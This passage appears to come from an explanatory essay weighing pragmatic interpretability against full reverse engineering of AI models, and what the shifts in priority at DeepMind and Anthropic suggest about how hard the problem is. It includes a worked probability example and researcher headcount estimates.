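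The orientations also overlap. OpenAI's work on sparse models aims for complete understanding by changing how a model is built, an approach that Barez and colleagues say may amount to a separate engineering program. Someone who studies training could use a simple probe as an early warning or look for a full theory of why a circuit forms. But the aims require different evidence. A steering vector that reliably changes behavior counts as a success in the pragmatic program but gives the ambitious program only a clue about the mechanism.

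Most researchers had not abandoned reverse engineering when DeepMind's team did. The Shallow Review (2025), a survey of technical AI safety, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. Both estimates are rough and predate Anthropic's announcement.

### Does a change of plan mean the problem is harder?

A laboratory may drop a goal because it is out of reach, because it is slow, or because something else is more pressing, and these reasons are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that a research program has a 5% chance of succeeding in any given year. Its chance of succeeding within 15 years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If the researchers come to believe that they have only three years, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, even though the problem is no harder. If they still have 15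 years but decide that the yearly chance is only 1%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵, which is also 14%. They might well drop the program in either case, so we have to rely on the reasons they give.

DeepMind's team gives reasons of both kinds. Its five obstacles are about feasibility, and it says that progress on ambitious work was disappointing. It also considers AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, likely enough within two to five years to favor work that could be useful by then. But the team would want quick feedback from proxy tasks even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects research without such feedback to go more slowly. Its change of plan is therefore some evidence that full reverse engineering is hard, at least with the methods of 2025. Anthropic's change of plan is much weaker evidence, because Lindsey's reasons would apply whether full reverse engineering was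 hard or easy.

We should be just as careful with the groups that carried on. Gao argues that the payoff would be large enough to justify the work even if success is unlikely. Goodfire sells interpretability, and Hendrycks has helped develop the alternative that the AI Frontiers essay recommends. An attempt at Gao's proposed interpretable GPT-1 would be better evidence than any of these positions. GPT-1 has only about 117 million parameters, so if researchers with capable AI agents still couldn't explain a model of that size after several years, it would be much harder to blame a lack of time.
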